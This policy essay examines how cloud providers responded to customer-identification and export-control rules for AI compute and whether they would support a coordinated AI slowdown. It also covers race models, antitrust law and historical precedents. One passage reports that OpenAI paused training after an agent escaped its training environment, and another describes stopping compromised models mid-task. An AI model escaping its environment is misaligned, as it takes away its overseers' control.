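Groups that don't sell cloud services raised some of the same concerns. The Global Network Initiative, a human rights organization, objected in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) to how the rule would make companies collect and disclose user information. Its members include large technology companies, so it is not wholly separate from them, but privacy is its usual subject. The Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, also described downsides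 to identity checks in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*. It was working on the alternative programs with the Cyber Threat Alliance, another signatory of the joint letter.

In its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advised Commerce to go ahead with customer identification alone and to explain more clearly what risk the AI reports should address. BSA, by contrast, was more willing to accept reports on the largest models than broad identity checks. Both wanted to separate the two duties, as did the joint letter and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). Commerce had combined a rule aimed at hacking with one aimed at AI, and the weaknesses of each made the other easier to attack.

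The department has published no final version. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. His own 2021 order on identity checks did not depend on Biden's, so a government could use it as a starting point for reviving that half of the rule.

### Limits by country

A week before Trump returned to office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted where AI chips could go. It set almost no limits for eighteen close allies, barred countries under US arms embargoes from getting any chips, and set caps for all other countries.

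The rule let large cloud companies based in the United States or an allied country apply for one authorization to build data centers around the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. An authorized company had to meet security requirements and keep most of its AI compute in allied countries, with no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. A cloud company based in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could not get this authorization and would have faced tighter limits.

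The rule also made providers responsible for some of what customers did. It created the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a foreign customer used an American cloud to train a controlled model and then took it abroad, the provider might have helped break the law. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that providers in this position should ask whether the customer planned to export the model and apply for a license if necessary.

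Hyperscalers objected to much of the rule, which suggests they weren't mainly trying to burden their rivals. Before it came out, Oracle executive Ken Glueck called it one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that caps on countries such as Poland, Israel and India would make customers there doubt that Microsoft could supply them, and that they might turn to China instead. He wanted to drop the caps and keep the security requirements.

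Microsoft's position makes commercial sense. The caps it wanted to remove from the rule limited its own sales, while the security requirements would have been easier for Microsoft to meet than for a small competitor. That doesn't make Smith insincere, since someone who cared only about security could take the same view.

In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protest from industry and US allies. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, so companies spent eighteen months unsure which parts still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) warned that exporters still needed a license, as they had since November 2023, to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the chips were going to a third country.

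### Priority for American buyers

Amazon and Microsoft have also supported a restriction that would have helped them get chips. The GAIN AI Act, which senators attached to the annual defense bill in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the act and that Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff it did too. Google and Meta had taken no position.

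Nvidia fought the bill, arguing that sales to China did not deprive American customers of anything. Amazon and Microsoft are two of its largest customers and depend on it for most of the chips they rent out, so they had something to lose by opposing it. Their support for the bill makes more sense if they expected chips to stay scarce. Google's silence is consistent with this, because it designs its own chips and gets a smaller share of what it needs from Nvidia.

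Congress left the measure out of the final defense law in December 2025. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal of licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review.

American buyers got a weak form of priority anyway. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must show that the chips it sends there will have no more than half the total performance of those it ships to US customers for use in the United States. It must also describe how the buyer checks its own customers and list the expected remote users in China and certain other countries. This was the first know-your-customer condition on rented AI chips to enter the rules after the 2024 proposal failed, and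 it applies to the exporter and the foreign buyer without adding any duty for American cloud providers.

### Closing the rental route

Members of Congress had meanwhile tried to settle the older legal question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to renting chips as well as shipping them. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by the data center contractor Introl. Any cloud company that lobbied against the bill therefore persuaded very few House members.

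The administration then acted without waiting for the bill to become law. The old advice held that remote access is not an export, so the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies the license requirement to the chip. This way, the government did not have to declare cloud services to be exports. Anyone who exports a chip, or transfers one abroad, needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that supplies a lot of compute to companies with a Chinese parent. The rule also applies when a data center that already has the chips starts renting to such companies.

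The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H200 that comes to about 15,800 units:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

A cluster of 760 H200s is small by frontier standards. Running at 35% of their top speed, the chips would need about twelve years to do 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, they would bring in about $17 million a year. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the training thresholds do, so a provider can't comply just by watching its few largest contracts.

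Large clouds also have a much harder time counting chips toward the limit than a small provider with one building, because the count covers linked data centers, meaning sites that share work and copy data as one system. A provider that rents 300 H200s to Chinese companies in each of Singapore, Frankfurt and Tokyo is under the limit at every site but over it if the three are linked.

Other parts of the rule favor American companies. Exporters now need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Amazon, for example, can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one and wait. The rule also exempts the recommendation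 systems of online shops and social networks, which lets providers keep some Chinese business.

Data centers must now do "robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect owners, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). This is in effect a know-your-customer rule, and unlike the 2024 proposal, it is in force. It is also narrower, since it targets Chinese ownership and a certain amount of compute. It does not require an identity check on everyone who rents a server or a report on what anyone trains.

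Companies had little chance to resist beforehand because Commerce issued an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Commerce said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February to get a license. This is an abrupt change from May, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop what they were already doing.

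The comments will be a better test than the 2024 letters of whether the hyperscalers' interests decide their positions. If they do, the companies will probably praise the exemption for US firms, ask for a higher limit and try to narrow the definition of linked data centers. It would be more surprising if one of them also asked for reports on large training runs.

### Duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that develop them. A cloud provider that only rents chips to a developer does not have to report the training run.

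Some European law makes American-style reporting harder. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to guard certain data held in Europe against unlawful access by foreign governments. Privacy law also limits how much personal information providers can collect and how long they can keep it. In their joint letter, the associations warned that identity checks could reopen the transatlantic dispute over data transfers. This was one of their stronger arguments, because European customers have worried for years about American agencies reading their data, and providers cannot remove that worry by spending more on compliance.

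The EU is also working on a Cloud and AI Development Act. *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work*, an October 2026 paper from CCIA, calls in its full title for "expanding capacity, preserving choice". A main concern for CCIA's members in Europe is that governments may steer buyers towards European clouds, which could cost these members far more than a duty to identify customers.

### Lobbying and promises

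Lobbying records may not show whether cloud providers backed or fought rules on who can rent compute. American companies must publish what they spend on federal lobbying each quarter and the bills and subjects they raised, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each subject. Amazon spent about $19 million in 2024 and Microsoft about $10 million, but Amazon's total also covers matters such as taxes, labor law and government contracts.

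Lobbying totals are tiny next to the business at stake. Amazon's cloud takes in about $21 million an hour, so a low figure doesn't mean that a company cares little about a rule. Changes in spending can be more informative. Nvidia spent well under $1 million in 2024 and several million in 2025, when Washington was debating the diffusion rule, sales to China and priority for American buyers. Companies can also seek influence through membership fees to trade associations, which did most of the detailed arguing over the 2024 proposal.

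Microsoft is the only provider with a prominent know-your-customer promise. In May 2023 it published a plan for AI regulation that included a principle it called KY3C, short for "know your cloud, know your customer, know your content." The plan also proposed licenses for the most capable models and the data centers that run them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the same case to the Senate that September.

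This episode is the hardest to explain by cost alone, because nobody had yet proposed a rule for Microsoft to head off, and its plan would have put new duties on its own business. Self-interest could also explain it, since Microsoft could have run licensed data centers more easily than a neocloud could, and licensing would have kept some newcomers out of the field that its partner OpenAI led. Yet Microsoft kept roughly the same position once there was an actual rule to respond to. Its 2024 letter asked for targeted checks, while Amazon's stressed the harm to American providers, and BSA, of which Microsoft is a member, endorsed know-your-customer rules for the most capable models.

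A rule aimed at foreign customers who rented enough compute to reach 10²⁶ operations would have had little effect on Microsoft. Few foreign companies rented that much in 2024, and Microsoft's largest AI customer, OpenAI, was American. No rule has yet required Microsoft to report on OpenAI, so its support for checking customers has not been tested in that way.

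## Would cloud providers support a coordinated slowdown?

Checking customers takes a cloud provider some staff time and loses it a few foreign sales. A coordinated slowdown, meaning an agreement or law under which several developers together limit or delay more capable AI, could reduce the rent a provider collects from its largest customers. How much it would lose depends on what the slowdown limits.

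### Four ways to slow down

Developers could agree on a ceiling for how capable their models may be. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed this on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the ceiling would rise as safety methods improve, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each level. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

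$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of words in a test text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower.

A limit of this kind would hardly reduce what developers pay to rent chips. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and improves from graded results. That training also uses rented chips. The cloud providers' own models might even benefit, because rivals held at a ceiling would be easier to catch. Stan (2026) reports in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* that Peter DeSantis, Amazon's AI chief, admitted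 in June that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap within a year. If Amazon caught up, its shares in Anthropic would probably lose some of their value.

A legal cap on the compute used to train any one model would also bind developers that refuse to join an agreement, but it would not limit total training compute. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier performs 10²⁶ operations in 16.5 days. If the cap were set at that level, the cluster's tenant could legally complete 22 training runs a year.

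If a coordinated slowdown capped the size of training runs, cloud providers would lose more on their networks than on their chips. Customers that could no longer train larger models would stop paying extra for the fast links that training needs, and they would sign smaller contracts as the old ones expired. The cap would also free some of the chips that Google uses for Gemini. The providers would probably have to measure their customers' computing use for the regulator.

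A temporary halt to frontier training of, say, a year would leave most of the contracted rent in place, because Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments. SpaceX is at much greater risk, because Anthropic will soon be able to end its SpaceX leases at short notice. The rent on those leases is $3.1 billion a month, so SpaceX could lose about $37 billion a year if Anthropic found no other use for the chips.

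For Amazon and Google, a fall in the value of their Anthropic shares could matter more than lost cloud income. At the early December price, a 10% drop in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $23 billion on paper. That is more than five years of profit from Amazon's minimum contract with Anthropic, which would earn it roughly $4.3 billion a year at its usual 39% margin.

Other customers would take some of the chips that a halt freed. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on a podcast in October that the company had sold out its capacity for 2026, most of 2027 and much of 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). But he also compared demand to a barbell, with AI labs using enormous amounts of compute at one end and companies using AI for simple savings, such as automated customer service, at the other. In the middle is ordinary business software,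 which mostly does not use AI yet because inference is still about ten times too expensive. A provider that had to rent its chips to customers in the middle would charge much less for them.

Finally, governments could halt the construction of new data centers. Jassy said Amazon commits money to buildings about two years ahead but buys servers only a few months ahead. So if companies could finish the sites already under way, capacity would keep growing for a couple of years. After that, owners of existing sites could charge more, and those with their own AI products could keep scarce space for themselves. Shares in AI developers would probably fall, because most of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has committed to compute is for later years, and much of that capacity does not exist yet.

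Such a halt would hurt Oracle most, because it needs the rent from unfinished sites to repay its debts.

| Company type | Capability limit | Cap on training compute | Year-long training halt | Halt to new data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: leading model, cloud, Anthropic shares | Keeps rent; Gemini cannot pull ahead | Gemini stops growing; spare chips to rent | Keeps most rent; shares probably fall | Existing sites gain value; shares probably fall |
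| Amazon and Microsoft: cloud, weaker models, shares in developers | Keep rent; own models can catch up | Keep rent at first; later contracts shrink | Keep most rent; shares probably fall | Existing sites gain value; part of the backlog undeliverable |
| Oracle and many neoclouds: rent and debt | Little change | Later contracts shrink | Safe only if tenants can keep paying | Heavy losses on unfinished sites |
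| SpaceX: own model, short leases to rivals | Little change | Tenants may leave | Largest quick loss of rent | Existing sites gain value |

The table assumes the limits apply worldwide. If a halt covered only the United States, a provider could build in another country, and a foreign developer could keep training.

### Why a provider would resist

Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and its CEO, Andy Jassy, says this still isn't enough to meet demand. He says most server contracts run for five years and usually break even after three. So a provider usually earns all its profit on a server in the last two years of the contract, and an interruption is expensive.

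Suppose Amazon buys $30 billion of servers that bring in $10 billion a year after running costs. The servers pay for themselves after three years and make a $20 billion profit over five. If a slowdown left them idle for one of those years, the profit would halve to $10 billion. Two idle years would reduce it to zero. Amazon would also still be paying for the buildings, which this example leaves out.

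Debt would make a slowdown harder on Oracle. A slowdown that delayed new sites would also delay the earnings Oracle needs to keep its credit rating, while it would still have to pay interest.

Jassy also made a political argument in the same interview, saying that the United States and the world have to build data centers because otherwise countries such as China would take the lead and set the norms. He was responding to complaints about data centers' water and electricity use, not to the AI labs' proposals, but the argument applies directly to a building halt. It is also a convenient argument for someone who sells compute. A limit that China had also signed would remove most of this worry.

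### Why a provider might agree

A provider may be spending heavily only because its competitors are. In that case, it would save money if they all cut spending together, but would lose customers if it cut spending alone.

Suppose two providers, P and Q, share customers worth $60 billion a year in profit. Each can spend an extra $10 billion a year on new sites. If only one does, it wins three-quarters of the customers. If both or neither do, they split the customers evenly. The table gives P's annual profit and then Q's, in billions of dollars.

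| | Q holds back | Q builds |
|---|---|---|
| **P holds back** | 30, 30 | 15, 35 |
| **P builds** | 35, 15 | 20, 20 |

Whatever Q does, P makes $5 billion more by building, and the same is true for Q. So both build and each makes $20 billion, although each would have made $30 billion if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable limit would be worth $10 billion a year to each.

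The example assumes that new sites only move customers from one provider to another. If they also bring in new business, both providers may earn more by building. Suppose the market grows to $90 billion when both build. Each then makes $35 billion, more than the $30 billion from holding back, so neither has any reason to want a limit. With these costs, a joint limit raises the providers' profits only if building adds less than $20 billion to the market.

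Jassy's account of sold-out capacity suggests that new sites currently bring in business. But part of that demand comes from developers buying compute to keep up with each other, and it might shrink if they all slowed down at once. Nobody knows how large that part is. Providers would find a joint limit much more attractive in a glut, when they were competing for too few tenants, than in a shortage.

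The risk of a disaster could also give providers a reason to support a slowdown. Suppose an accident involving a very capable model led governments to shut down much of the industry, and each provider lost $250 billion. In the growing market, each provider makes $5 billion more a year by building. That gain would disappear if building raised the yearly chance of a disaster by two percentage points, since 2% of $250 billion is $5 billion. A provider that thought the extra risk was one point would still prefer to build. People who don't own cloud companies might still want a slowdown, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on them.

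Providers could also make money from existing models during a slowdown. On Amazon's October earnings call, Jassy predicted that six to eight models would be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Jassy thinks Bedrock, which sells access to many developers' models, could grow as large as EC2, Amazon's basic computer rental service. If he is right, most of Amazon's customers won't need the newest frontier model, and a limit on frontier training would cost Amazon much less than its current contracts suggest. Jassy has a reason to hope he is right, because Amazon doesn't make one of the best models.

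### What race models say

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the developers' side of this problem. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, or how much teams mind losing.

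With two teams that know each other's skill, we can work out how careful the leader will be. Suppose the leader is ahead in skill by Δ and chooses care *s*. The other team can overtake only by cutting its own care to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore be careful only up to the point where these are equal:

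$$s - \Delta = (1-e)\,s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), it chooses care of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the rival would get half the benefit from the leader's success (*e* = 0.5), the leader chooses care of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. In the paper's model, extra teams can also increase the danger, and the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

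That last finding complicates the current discussion about perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's scores in November, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. In the model, sharing this information without an agreement makes the race more dangerous, because each team learns exactly how little care it can get away with. But teams in the model cannot make agreements, and in real life shared scores would also let companies check that the others were keeping to a limit.

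*Racing to the precipice* models an AI race without suppliers. The teams' skill is fixed before the race starts, whereas real developers get much of theirs by buying computing power. The model also leaves out income during the race, but cloud providers are paid while it continues. It has one winner and one final disaster, while real accidents so far have been smaller and have come one at a time.

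A supplier that owned equal shares in both teams wouldn't mind which one won, so its *e* would be close to zero and it would want the winner to be careful. Amazon is roughly in this position, although it has much more at stake in Anthropic than in OpenAI. But the developers decide how careful to be, and Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, includes the price of compute in a model where developers divide their spending between safety and performance. If the developers are alike, making compute more expensive increases safety only if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety. Otherwise, higher prices make a disaster more likely. So a halt to new data centers, which would raise the price of compute, might not make developers more careful.

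### What the companies have said

Leaders of AI labs have been more willing to talk about slowing down than leaders of cloud providers. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to set safety standards and test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Altman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft publicly praised the proposal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories.

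In September, Amodei published a plan for AI companies and democratic governments to coordinate a slowdown first and then try to bring in authoritarian governments. Huamani (2026) collected the reactions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said about Amodei's plan that "the direction is correct" but the details needed work. His boss, Sundar Pichai, appears to have left the subject to him, even though Pichai, not Hassabis, decides how much Google spends on data centers and whether to rent its chips to Anthropic.

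Nadella welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" (making AI systems act as people intend) and the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the labs. But he objected to a handful of companies controlling the process, and wanted other countries, industries and universities to take part. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with the aim of safe development but said that treating models like people, as he thinks Anthropic does with Claude, makes the risks worse. Neither endorsed a particular limit or date.

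In October some headlines said that Nadella wanted an "emergency brake" for AI, but this had nothing to do with slowing the industry. *Nadella calls for AI emergency brake* (IANS, 2026) quotes him telling companies to assume any model they use may be compromised and to make sure their staff can stop it mid-task. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists this as one of seven rules for running AI inside companies. Microsoft sells the software that companies would use to run models this way, so the advice is good for its business as well as for safety.

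Amazon was more reserved. It told Reuters in September that it didn't see "a choice between progress and safety" and that developers should release models only after rigorous testing. It "stopped short of calling for an industry slowdown", according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), though it did say there were risks if the industry didn't act together. Until then, Amazon had not commented publicly on the argument over AI safety, which Anthropic had started, according to 李 (2026) in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*.

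Jassy went further in the October interview, saying that cybersecurity was a more urgent threat than stranger scenarios in which AI destroys humanity, according to 虎嗅's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026). Moore (2026) reports in *'Get the foundation right'* that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in November that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

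Oracle appears to have said nothing about a coordinated slowdown. Reporters have less reason to ask because it doesn't train frontier models. But it has more to lose than almost any other provider if its customers stop growing. Its silence could mean that it opposes a slowdown, is indifferent to one, or is being cautious because of its lenders.

Elon Musk supported Amodei, saying "Dario is right." Rental income explains this statement less well than any other by someone who rents out compute, because SpaceX depends so heavily on short leases to Anthropic. Wanting time for Grok to catch up would explain it better, and Musk has also warned about AI for many years.

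Two executives rejected the idea. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that "we don't need any new laws", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company should take responsibility for its own safety. Huang's position is unsurprising, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly everybody in the race. Income from renting out compute doesn't explain Zuckerberg's position, because Meta has so far earned little from it. He may care more about keeping Meta free to catch up with the leading labs, though a capability ceiling would arguably help it do that.

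### What they have done

A company gives up little by saying it supports a slowdown, especially if it does not expect one to happen. Only OpenAI has reported stopping. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI paused unilaterally, which puts a company at a greater disadvantage than a coordinated pause would.

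The pause was also a small test of what providers would lose. Microsoft booked $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that included September, well above its average of about $6 billion over the previous four quarters, so the pause did not visibly reduce Microsoft's income. One developer's pause, perhaps a short one, is weak evidence about a year-long halt across the industry, but the result is consistent with contracts protecting the providers' rent at first.

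Microsoft is still increasing its capital spending, and Amazon CEO Andy Jassy wants to spend more than the company's $220 billion if he can. None of the large providers has announced spending cuts for safety or offered developers contracts that suspend payments during a pause. Such a contract offer would be better evidence of support than any statement, because it would cost the provider money.

OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also leaves out the parts that would cost somebody money. It presents limits on superintelligence alongside the need to keep building smarter AI but, as Constantin points out, does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on measuring capability but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models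 capable and is easy to game. So the two leading developers agree that limits may be necessary but don't yet agree on what to measure.

### When rivals agree to limit output

Competition law makes a coordinated slowdown harder. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Executives who make one can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

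A safety motive is not a reliable defense in an antitrust case. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition and the engineers could not overrule it.

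Agreements to hold back a technology can be illegal in Europe too. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required, although they had the technology. Unlike AI labs agreeing to limit something potentially dangerous, the carmakers were limiting something useful to the public. But the case shows that companies can break the law by agreeing on how good their products will be, even if they never discuss prices.

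The agreements that would save cloud providers the most money also carry the greatest legal risk. An agreement between Amazon, Microsoft and Google to build fewer data centers would raise prices for thousands of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, and a regulator would probably treat it as an ordinary cartel. An agreement between developers to delay training one dangerous type of model would be easier to defend, but it would save the providers less.

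Companies have several possible ways around the problem:

- They can ask for a law. American courts protect joint lobbying even when rivals want a rule that would reduce competition, and companies that follow a law binding everyone don't need to agree with each other. The employees who signed the July statement took roughly this route.
- They can ask the government to approve an agreement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets officials approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and gives the companies a defense against competition lawsuits. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.
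- They can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department then says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, though it can change its mind.
- Each company can set its own limit and publish it. This is legal if the companies really decide separately, but the limit disappears as soon as one of them drops it.

Hassabis's model of a stockbrokers' regulator has a legal advantage. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* that competition law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions because a federal agency supervised them. If Congress gave an agency the same kind of authority over an AI standards body, that body might be able to set limits that the companies could not safely agree on by themselves. An industry body without a supervising agency would not get this protection.

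Each of the stronger options needs a willing government. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". President Trump called the fears about AI safety a hoax, according to 李. But the administration intervened twice in the early summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, so it will act in particular cases even though it opposes a general pause. Until it changes its position, a cloud provider can support a slowdown in principle with little risk that one will happen.

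### Industries that asked for limits

In 1969 American cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio. They were spending heavily to win smokers from each other, and none could stop alone. They asked Congress for an exemption from competition law so they could stop together. Congress instead passed a ban, which took effect in January 1971. Advertising spending fell sharply at first, then recovered within a few years as the companies moved the money to magazines and billboards.

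Cigarette companies also had a motive besides saving money. Broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had to give free airtime to messages against smoking, which were hurting sales, and those messages mostly disappeared along with the advertisements. The companies accepted a limit on one form of competition but could still sell as many cigarettes as before. AI companies might similarly favor a limit on perplexity, since they would still be free to compete through reinforcement learning.

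DuPont is a closer comparison for a cloud provider because it supplied other companies. It was the world's largest maker of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals that those companies used in refrigerators and air conditioners. It resisted regulation for years, but in 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, it endorsed international limits. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

The evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer had become much stronger by then, but DuPont also had commercial reasons to support a treaty. It expected the United States to regulate CFCs anyway, and a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, and it was developing substitutes that it could sell at higher prices.

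Cloud providers share some of these conditions. A worldwide slowdown would also bind their competitors. Developers' research spending makes up perhaps 5% to 8% of Microsoft's revenue, a larger share than CFCs were of DuPont's, but not enough to threaten the company. Losing that spending could threaten Oracle. The main difference is that DuPont's customers had to pay more for the replacement chemicals, while a cloud provider that moved its chips from training to everyday business software would probably have to charge less.
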